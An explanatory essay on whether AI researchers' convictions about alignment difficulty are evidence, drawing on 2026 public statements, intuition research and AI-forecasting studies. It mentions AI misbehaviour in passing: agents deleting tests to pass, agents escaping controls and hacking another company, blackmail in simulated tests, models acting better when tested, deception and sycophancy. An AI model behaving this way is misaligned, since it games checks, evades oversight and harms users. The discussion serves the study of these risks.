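# Should AI researchers' intuitions about alignment count as evidence for safety priorities?

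## What are AI researchers convinced of, and what is being asked about it?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a misaligned coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of fixing the program. Many people who build AI systems say they are convinced that alignment will be very hard for systems much more capable than today's, or that AI is advancing dangerously fast. They can usually give some of their reasons, but rarely enough to fully persuade a doubter. People therefore disagree about whether anyone else should treat these convictions as evidence when deciding which safety research to fund and which kinds of AI development to allow.

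The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In the posts, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. He wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words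 for the press but admit their fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to", as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. This is consistent with his first post, which concerns systems that nobody has built. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the 10% figure is his own and that Anthropic has not adopted it as a company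 estimate.

The BBC then asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about the figure. He said that a 10% chance seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. In the same answer he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's estimates when the podcaster Ezra Klein put them to him. Scribner (2026) quotes his reply in *Enough predictions*: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang said that no research supports the figure, that such predictions do harm (they might scare young people out of going to college, for instance), and that the track record of AI doomers is "literally horrible". Hinton largely agrees about the lack of research. He had told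 CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. But Huang takes this as a reason to stop predicting catastrophe, while Hinton thinks it doesn't entitle anyone to assume that the risk is tiny.

Much of the reaction concerned the researchers' and executives' motives rather than the claim itself. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the statements might be partly public relations before the companies' stock market debuts. Hinton says that Huang wants to sell more chips. Against the marketing theory, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his stock would have vested. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which his former colleague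 Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his own equity for a 1% higher chance of getting through this alive. These details matter a little, because statements that researchers didn't believe would not show what experience in the field has taught them. But the details only establish sincerity. Researchers can sincerely believe something false, and Huang could be right about the risk even if he wants to sell chips.

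### Two convictions

The September posts run together two beliefs that are worth pulling apart.

One conviction is that alignment is hard, as Hubinger's remark about the missing plan suggests. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, says in a post that there is no viable scientific plan for the risks from recursively self-improving AI. Bilal Chughtai, who resigned from Google DeepMind after working on alignment there, wrote that the field's understanding of how to train systems that "deeply want what we want" is "extremely rudimentary", according to Asianet Newsable.

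The other belief is that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. Chughtai also says that capabilities are improving much faster than alignment research. He points to AI agents solving difficult mathematical problems and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that as AI overtakes people in more and more areas, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had argued in July that frontier AI is advancing faster than society's ability to understand its risks. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI says he doesn't know what probability he puts on literal extinction, but he calls the current pace "frankly terrifying".

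A person can hold either belief without the other. Someone might regard alignment as an ordinary engineering problem that needs twenty years, and be alarmed because the companies won't take that long. Someone else might think it is close to unsolvable but not worry, because they expect superintelligence to be a century off. Disagreements often concern only one of the two beliefs. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, disagrees with Coxon mostly about speed. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he still finds the account "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo.

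Different facts also bear on the two beliefs. Researchers can measure pace, at least roughly, by recording what successive models can do. They can't measure how hard it is to align a system that does not exist, so they have to rely more heavily on analogy and experience to judge it. The remedies also differ, because slowing down deals directly with the worry about pace but helps with a hard problem only if researchers have some idea of what to do with the extra time.

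Hubinger's forecast depends on AI progress being fairly fast and alignment being fairly hard. If alignment turned out easy, fast progress would not lead to the disaster he describes, and if progress stalled, researchers would have more time to solve alignment.

Confidence that things will go well is very often an intuition too. Huang has said there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, a figure that NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* sets beside Hinton's. He does not regard AI as free of risk in general, but no experiment or model produces his 0% or Hinton's 10%. Hinton has made this reply himself. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), he called Huang's confidence misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.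 Huang's appeal to the doomers' track record is at least the right kind of argument, since a run of false alarms would be a reason to start from a low estimate, though it would not justify an estimate of zero.

The same standard applies to Hinton. If nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, it is not obvious how he can justify calling 1% very foolish. His best defence is probably that people facing something wholly new should not be nearly certain about how it will turn out. That seems right, and it is a strong reason to reject 0%, but a much weaker reason to prefer 10% to 1%.

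### Intuitions, evidence and numbers

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without steps the person can fully report. For example, a researcher might read a colleague's plan for a training run and feel sure that it will fail, but need another day to work out where. A conviction is an intuition that someone holds firmly enough for it to guide what they say or do. Coxon's conviction led him to give up a job. His description of it also shows how much stronger a conviction can be than the reasons given for it. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* quotes him as saying that the thought of an alien mind that people don't fully understand is "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario".

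Few convictions rest entirely on intuition. Coxon's rests partly on an argument that companies under pressure to race will cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, so his argument is a prediction about what pressure will do later. Outsiders can assess it regardless of who made it. They can also partly check Hubinger's claim that there is no plan, by asking Anthropic to show them one. But they cannot retrace his step from "no plan" to "more than 10%", because his post does not derive the figure from his technical reasons for worry, which come partly from work on how AI systems behave. The dispute is about the part of a researcher's confidence that the stated reasons don't account for, since other people can evaluate the stated reasons themselves.

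Formal evidence means experiments, measurements, proofs and explicit models that others can inspect. Anthropic's researchers have run controlled tests in which models used blackmail in simulated environments. A sceptic can ask what instructions the model had, how often it used blackmail, and whether the setup left it any other way to reach its goal. A sceptic can't examine a feeling of dread in the same way. Evidence that is open to inspection isn't necessarily conclusive, though. A test on a present model bears only indirectly on a superintelligence, which is the system Hubinger is worried about.

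Formal evidence and personal judgement also mix within a single document. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated both the current risk from certain forms of misalignment and the risk of catastrophic harm from automated AI research as low, but said it was less confident in the second rating than before. Tests can inform such ratings, but someone still has to judge whether the results justify calling a risk "low".

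A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. The shorthand p(doom) means a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that nobody should give such numbers, because stating a probability implies expertise that nobody has.

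People who do give probabilities attach them to different events and deadlines, so comparing them can be misleading. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Hinton's 10–20% is for "catastrophic harm" in one report and "societal collapse" in another, and neither report gives a date. Huang's estimate of zero covers only the period to 2030, so someone who expected the danger to begin in 2031 could agree with both Huang and Hubinger.

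### Three questions

When a researcher reports a conviction, it raises three questions. The first is whether their holding it is evidence that the claim is true, which depends on whether someone in their position would be less likely to hold it if the claim were false. The second is how strong that evidence is, if it is evidence at all. The third is whether it justifies changing what people work on, or what companies and governments permit.

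Public argument tends to move from one of these to another. Hinton told the Guardian in October that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. That is a good answer about what to do with a 10% risk, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is 10%. Huang moves the other way and concludes that people should stop voicing the worry because the number lacks a scientific basis.

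Suppose that 10 buses in a fleet of 1,000 have failing brakes (the figures are invented). An experienced mechanic walks past each bus as it pulls in and sometimes gets a bad feeling that she can't explain. She gets this feeling from 5 of the 10 dangerous buses and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so 5 of her 104 bad feelings are correct. A bus that makes her uneasy therefore has just under a 5% chance of having failing brakes, compared with 1% for a bus picked at random.

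Her unease is evidence of bad brakes because she feels it five times as often when the brakes are bad as when they are good. It is weak evidence in the sense that the bus is still about 95% likely to be fine. The company should still inspect the bus, though not scrap it, because an inspection takes half an hour and a crash could kill people. If she felt uneasy equally often with good and bad brakes, her unease would not be evidence, but the inspection might still be worth doing because of the original 1% chance that the brakes were bad.

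Proposals about AI also range from modest to drastic. Funding more alignment research is closer to inspecting the bus. Coxon thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which is closer to taking the whole fleet off the road. A conviction could be more than enough to justify the research but far from enough to justify the ban. But the mechanic's case was easy because someone could go back and count how often her bad feelings turned out to be right. No one can do the same for Hubinger, because there are no past superintelligences to check.

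## When is an expert's intuition evidence at all?

The mechanic's unease was evidence of bad brakes because she felt it five times as often when the brakes were bad as when they were good. That five is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable an observation is if a claim is true as if it is false. The same arithmetic works for a researcher's conviction about alignment, but nobody has counted the cases, so we have to guess the ratio.

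Suppose a person has 10% credence that alignment is very hard, and then learns that a researcher is convinced it is. Suppose also that researchers like her would feel convinced with probability 0.8 if alignment were very hard and 0.5 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. This raises the person's odds from 1 to 9 to 1.6 to 9. Their credence is now 1.6/10.6, or about 15%.

Now suppose that researchers would feel convinced with probability only 0.2 if alignment were not very hard. The ratio becomes 4, and the credence rises from 10% to about 31%. The researcher might be equally frightened and give up the same job in both versions of the example. The versions differ in how often people like her would feel this way if alignment were not very hard.

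Most arguments over whether to trust worried researchers are about how likely they would be to worry even if the danger weren't real. When Wendy Hall suggested that some of the September warnings were partly public relations, she was in effect saying that AI companies would issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real. The same test applies to people who aren't worried. If the head of a chip company would very probably sound confident in either case, his confidence should barely change anyone's mind. The same goes for the worry of a person who chose a career in AI safety, if she would very probably be worried in either case.

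A researcher's lack of conviction is evidence too. In the first version of the example, a researcher is unconvinced with probability 0.2 if alignment is very hard and 0.5 if it isn't. Learning that she is unconvinced should therefore lower the probability that alignment is very hard from 10% to about 4%.

The strength of a feeling could matter indirectly. If researchers who feel dread were right more often than those who feel mildly uneasy, dread would be stronger evidence than unease. But somebody would have to show that stronger feelings are more often right in this field, and psychologists have found that in many fields they aren't.

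It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. Someone who becomes more worried because of Coxon's argument about companies racing each other has already used part of what convinced him. If they then treat his conviction as separate evidence, they should ask only how many times more likely he would be to hold it, given that argument, if alignment were hard than if it weren't. That ratio could be close to 1 for a researcher who has published all of her reasons.

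### An unsolved problem feels far away

Researchers who haven't solved a problem don't know which of their ideas will work, whether the solution is one year away or thirty, so the work might feel equally hopeless in both cases. The usual example is Wilbur Wright, who predicted in 1901 that people would not fly in his lifetime. He and his brother Orville flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

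The story is true, though the number in it varies. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web history of the brothers' experiments, reproduces Wilbur's account. The brothers had built a larger glider, but it still produced too little lift, and they suspected that the published figures they had used to calculate lift were wrong. Their longest glide covered 389 feet. Octave Chanute, an engineer who was there, assured them that nobody had got better results. They considered the experiments a failure anyway, and Wilbur predicted that people would fly some day but that "it would not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris he remembered saying fifty years, and Orville later remembered the number as a thousand.

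Wright had good reason to be discouraged, since the glider lifted less than the brothers had calculated. But that winter they corrected the figures by measuring lift in a home-made wind tunnel. A fixable mistake can discourage an inventor as much as a fundamental obstacle, because the inventor doesn't yet know which it is.

Some people who write about AI risk use the story to argue that very powerful AI could be close even if its builders feel that it is decades away. Others use it to argue that alignment researchers who despair of their problem might be a year from the crucial idea. In both arguments, the feeling of distance has a likelihood ratio near 1. If alignment researchers would feel stuck with probability 0.9 when the solution is decades off, and 0.8 when it is two years off, then learning that they feel stuck should raise someone's probability that it is decades off only from 50%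 to 53%.

But one anecdote can't establish those probabilities. People repeat Wright's prediction because it was so badly wrong, while nobody collects quotations from inventors who correctly gave up on perpetual motion. The argument also gives no reason to think that a solution is near, because a ratio of 1 leaves a person's estimate unchanged. And it applies only to a general sense of being stuck. If a researcher can explain why a particular alignment method will fail, other people can check the explanation without relying on her feelings about the field.

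Wright's bad prediction was about dates. He was a good judge of gliders, and he found out within seconds whether each one flew as he expected. But he had never watched a technology like the aeroplane go from failed glider to working machine, so he had no experience from which to judge how long that takes.

### How people come to have reliable intuitions

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report that they mostly agreed about intuition, after several years of trying to work out where they disagreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often right.

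Kahneman and Klein follow the psychologist Herbert Simon in defining skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something stored in memory, which provides the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two he had expected them to choose between. They imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changed or dropped it if it wouldn't.

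Experts can recognise something without being able to say what it is. Klein's colleagues studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Questioning them about specific incidents revealed a range of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature, and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So it's a mistake to dismiss a researcher's conviction merely because she can't fully explain it.

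But Kahneman and Klein say this works only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, meaning that observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person needs prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker is regular enough because a good player's bets succeed more often over time, even though she loses plenty of hands. Predicting the price of a single stock fails the first condition, because if publicly available information could predict the price, it would already have changed.

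When the conditions aren't met, people still have intuitions, and these feel the same as reliable ones. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

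Kahneman and Klein trace part of this illusion to the fact that confidence often depends on how well information fits together, even if the information is poor. Someone who hears the same flimsy claim from five sources can become very sure of it, so the strength of a conviction is a poor guide to its likelihood ratio.

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback reliably corrects a person's mistakes, from wicked ones, where the feedback is misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. He had lots of practice and quick feedback, but the feedback confirmed an ability he didn't have.

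In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found real expertise among professionals such as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among others, such as experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The professions that did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback. It also helped if the thing they judged stayed the same, which puts AI researchers at a disadvantage because AI keeps changing.

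Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. An auditor might be excellent at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that most experts are like this, and that it causes a lot of overconfidence because neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill stops. Whether an AI researcher is an expert is therefore too coarse a question. Similarly, according to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that experts' skill in making decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

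The best-known evidence on long-range forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s onwards, he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them for probabilities, such as the chance that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. He then compared tens of thousands of these forecasts with what had happened, sometimes many years later. At long-term political forecasting, the experts did no better than untrained people who read the newspapers. Simple statistical rules that projected past patterns forward did better than the experts.

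Tetlock's study shows that knowing a great deal about a subject needn't make a person any good at predicting its distant future. His experts knew much more about their countries than the newspaper readers did, but their long-term forecasts were no better. Kahneman and Klein conclude from the study that such prediction is impossible. They ask us to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody could say how. Their conclusion seems too strong, because if simple rules beat the experts, there were some regularities that the experts failed to use.

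### Three judgements an AI researcher makes

An AI researcher's expertise is probably as uneven as an auditor's. Her judgements about a training run, a current model and a future superintelligence meet the conditions to very different degrees.

Debugging a training run comes closest to firefighting. While a model trains, the researcher watches its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. If the loss jumps, she might suspect corrupted data or a learning rate that is too high, which means the model changes too much at each step. She can change the setting, restart the run, and often know by the next day whether she was right. After a few years she has seen hundreds of these cases. When she feels that a run is going wrong but can't yet find the cause, her colleagues should take that seriously, for the same reason doctors should listen to the neonatal nurses.

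Even here the feedback can mislead her. The largest runs cost too much to repeat, so she gets little practice with them. If she changes three settings at once and the loss recovers, she doesn't learn which one mattered. If she always stops the runs she expects to fail, she never finds out how many would have recovered. Like Hogarth's physician, she could grow more confident for years without becoming more skilled.

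The case for trusting intuition is more mixed when a researcher predicts what a current model will do. Suppose she thinks that a coding agent will delete the tests it can't pass. She can give it a hundred programming tasks that afternoon and count how often it does. But companies replace their models every few months, and what she learned about one model may not apply to the next. She also learns mostly about common behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, she could work with it every day and never see it. Test results can even mislead her, if the model behaves better when there are signs that it is being tested. Theory alone can't settle how good researchers are at these predictions, but others can check their past forecasts.

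Judging a superintelligence fails the practice condition, since there are none to practise on. Nobody knows whether the environment is regular either. There may well be stable relationships between how people train a system and what it does that hold at every level of ability, but researchers could only have learned them from weaker systems. Kahneman and Klein describe firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the steel supports has unexpectedly been damaged. The firefighters have years of relevant experience, some of it still useful, but they have had no opportunity to learn how that building will behave.

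Feedback from today's models could make people too confident or too worried about superintelligence. Suppose an alignment method works only as long as people can check the system's output. An engineer who uses it will get years of good results and may come to feel that alignment is routine, even though the method will fail once systems become too capable to check. A researcher whose job is to find models misbehaving will see misbehaviour all day and may come to feel that it's everywhere.

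None of this makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1. Kahneman and Klein say that intuitions can be right without coming from skill, and that rough rules of thumb are often useful. A conviction about superintelligence also usually has several parts. A researcher might have observed that training often produces goals slightly different from the intended ones, expect this to continue in more capable systems, and believe that small differences will then be disastrous. She has direct experience of the first part, so it deserves some weight, but she has no experience of the last. If she reports only her overall conviction, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the part she knows about.

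One judgement that researchers might be well placed to make about superintelligence is that it doesn't fit the cases they know. Klein emphasises that real experts are good at noticing this kind of mismatch. Some physicians, for instance, can tell when a patient's symptoms don't match any familiar diagnosis and they need to look for an unusual one. When an alignment researcher says that her methods were not made for systems smarter than the people supervising them, she may be using this ability. That is a reason to distrust both her usual methods and anyone's confidence that they will be enough. It isn't a reason to expect human extinction, just as a physician who notices that a case is strange doesn't yet know that the patient will die.

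Researchers' intuitions about the pace of AI progress are better evidence than their intuitions about alignment, at least over short periods. Someone who expects the next model to do some task finds out within months whether they were right. A forecast about AI in 2040 is much more like the forecasts Tetlock collected.

### When the gut is too calm

People can also have an intuition that everything will be normal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes his own in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). For years he found the arguments for AI risk strong enough to take seriously, but he still instinctively expected ordinary life to continue. He thought this might be a sign that the arguments were wrong, since gut feelings are sometimes more accurate than explicit reasoning. He has since come to give his instinctive scepticism less weight.

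He changed his mind after noticing that he felt surprised by things he already believed. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet when he tried the latest ones he felt shocked and more worried. Similarly, he saw a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated world, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party, and he immediately felt more inclined to think that people are living in a computer simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. The picture in the paper made the idea vivid, but he learned little from it.

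A person who feels calm about anything distant and unfamiliar will feel calm whether or not the danger is real, so their calm has a likelihood ratio near 1. Carlsmith compares this to how people feel about death. Most people go about their lives without feeling that they are going to die, and the lack of that feeling is not much evidence that they won't.

He draws a rule from this about changes of mind that you can foresee. Roughly, if you already expect that AI will get much better, and that you'll be frightened when it does, you should be more frightened now. More exactly, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, each weighted by how likely you are to end up holding it.

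Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Imagine a person who gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence in catastrophe today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If they say 10% today, because GPT-6 is far away and nothing feels wrong yet, their numbers are inconsistent.

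Carlsmith found the same kind of mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be developed by 2070 and a 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems are developed. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

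The averaging rule also limits how likely anyone should think a large change in their estimate is. Someone at 10% can't consistently give themselves more than a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%, because the average would then be above 10% even if they dropped to zero in every other case. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The limit also applies to people who are 99.99% sure of catastrophe, who should be at least 99% sure that they will never fall to 99%. If Huang means his 0% literally, no evidence could ever raise his estimate.

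The rule allows people to predict which way their own opinion will probably move, though it is often misremembered as forbidding this. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there's a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. They know that if there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. Most likely they will see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. They still shouldn't move to 10% now, because there is a 20% chance that they'll see the sign and drop to zero. Similarly, a person who thinks AI is probably safe can expect to become a little more worried as powerful AI gets closer, but they can't consistently expect to jump from 8% to 50% just because the sign didn't appear.

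The rule also assumes that the later credence will be the better one. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate while still at home. Similarly, someone who expects to become more worried about AI after joining a worried team should adopt that worry in advance only to the extent that they expect it to come from learning something rather than from absorbing the team's mood.

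An expert's estimate can also vary with mood. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe strikes him as oddly specific. One of Grace's suggestions is that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their estimate depends on which part it is. A result by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin helps distinguish such swings from learning. If a person updates correctly, the squares of their changes in credence add up, on average, to the reduction in their uncertainty, where uncertainty is the credence multiplied by one minus the credence. Someone at 10% starts with an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A single swing to 40% adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum, which is as much as all their changes should add up to, on average, by the time they are certain. A person who makes that swing every few weeks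 is almost certainly not responding to evidence, and their average over several months is a better guide than what they said on a bad day.

Carlsmith adds that nobody should keep an old number just to be consistent. If someone said 0.1% last year and now has good reason to say 10%, they should admit they were wrong. The old figure probably never came with carefully worked-out expectations about the future.

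A more serious limitation is that the rule tests only whether a person's credences are consistent. The 42% in Carlsmith's example depends on the 50% he imagines for someone who meets a scary-smart GPT-6. A person who would only go up to 15% should say 14% today, and is just as consistent. Choosing between them requires knowing how frightening such a model ought to be, which is again a judgement about systems nobody has practice with. Carlsmith tends to trust his future reactions because his future self will have seen more. He applies this in both directions, and says that if he finds a much more advanced AI less scary than he expected, he should count that as evidence too. But an impressive demonstration can also frighten people just by being vivid, as distance keeps them calm. His argument is a good reason to give little weight to a calm gut feeling, but it would support a frightened one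 only if people frightened by earlier models had tended to be right about what came next.

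## How good have AI researchers' intuitions been where they could be checked?

Nobody can yet check AI researchers' intuitions about superintelligence, but some of their smaller predictions now have known outcomes. Researchers have predicted which of two methods would work better and how soon a model would win a gold medal in mathematics, and programmers have predicted how much AI tools would speed them up. The record is uneven. People were bad at judging some things they deal with every week, and even the experts in a large forecasting tournament expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

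### Picking the better idea

Deciding which idea to try next is a large part of a researcher's job. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers do this. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to do things its developers trained it to refuse). A language model summarised each idea, leaving out the results. The task was to pick the idea that had done better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) in the paper that compared them.

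Wen and colleagues paid 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to judge 45 of these pairs. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment, with five researchers assigned to each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the others had read widely in it. They had to pick a winner and write down a reason, and spent about nine minutes on a typical pair.

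The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about as many as random guessing would get right on average.

The test had only forty-five pairs. A panel that was right 60% of the time in the long run would score this low in about 9% of such tests, so the experts may have had a little skill that didn't show in their score. But a panel that was right 70% of the time would almost never score this low.

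Wen and colleagues also tried counting only the best expert on each topic, which raised the score to 60%. But they chose the best experts by their scores on these same 45 pairs, and luck alone could produce a rise like that. If five people each tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The experts also hardly agreed with one another. Each matched the majority 75% of the time, but five coin-tossers would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority.

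To test whether anyone could have done better from the written summaries, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, further on 6,000 older pairs with their answers and let it look up earlier papers. It got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right (64.4%), compared with their 22, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The seven-pair lead over the experts could be luck, but the result on the full set is too good to be chance. So the summaries contained useful clues, and the experts either missed them or gave them the wrong weight. For example, they often picked the more mathematically complex idea even when it was the worse one.

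Researchers mostly publish when their new idea beats the old ones, so a model could do well by spotting the newer idea, without understanding either one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the model did about equally well when the older idea had won. They also tested it on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. They accept that the model might still rely on some superficial feature they didn't think of.

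The same model did no better than chance before it was trained on the 6,000 answers, so general knowledge of AI wasn't enough. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled intuition needs a lot of practice with clear feedback, and researchers get very little of it. The unpublished ideas came from an earlier study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. At that rate, a person working 2,000 hours a year would learn the results of about 19 ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models on the same kind of task, using pairs from public leaderboards, where results are easy to collect.

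The test leaves out much of what researchers use intuition for. Both ideas in each pair had already seemed worth building and publishing, so the test doesn't measure how well researchers reject weaker ideas earlier, something good researchers may be excellent at. The experts also couldn't run a small trial before deciding, as they could in their own labs. But a researcher who reads a description of a new alignment method and feels sure that it will or won't work is in a similar position to these experts, and her feeling deserves little weight until she can give a reason for it.

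### Predicting when training will go wrong

Alignment researchers care more about what training does to a model's behaviour than about which method scores higher. Betley and colleagues (2025) described one such effect, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on examples with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, call such misbehaviour unexpected.

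A few famous surprises can't show how often researchers are right. A better test is to ask researchers for a probability before each of many experiments and compare their answers with the results.

Chen and colleagues did this with AI models as the forecasters. They trained 17 models on 32 data sets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested each kind with 200 multiple-choice questions, each of which had one bad answer. In one question, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer congratulates them. For every combination of model, data set and misbehaviour, a forecaster read part of the data set and gave a probability that training on it would make the model choose the bad answer clearly more often.

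When Chen and colleagues simply asked the leading models, the models scored close to chance. On a version of the test where the right answer was yes half the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0%. When models forecast how training would change their own behaviour, they did worse than chance.

Breaking the judgement into parts worked better. An AI auditor searched the data and reported its flaws. A second model used the report to rate how consistently the data pushed towards a given kind of misbehaviour, and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general. A formula combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had appeared after earlier training runs and how often the model chose bad answers to begin with. This method got 69.7% right and did better than a model that could see how weaker models had turned out after training on the same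 data.

These forecasters were AI models, and alignment researchers might do better or worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the experiment shows that this kind of failure is fairly predictable, and that these models predicted it badly when they relied on an overall impression of the data. The formula used past results to set the weight of each sign, whereas a researcher with a strong overall impression but no such results has to guess the weights.

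The experiment also resembles, on a small scale, what people do when they worry about superintelligence. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five strongest with data that had not been used to fit it. Lessons from the weaker models carried over reasonably well to the stronger ones. But the five strongest included GPT-4.1, which is a long way from superintelligence, and a multiple-choice answer is only a stand-in for behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used the method to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually chose fewer bad answers, but an audit of their open-ended conversations found little benefit.

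### Judging one's own work

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers can tell how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they regularly worked on. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools such as the code editor Cursor Pro.

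Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time. After finishing the tasks, the developers still thought AI had made them faster.

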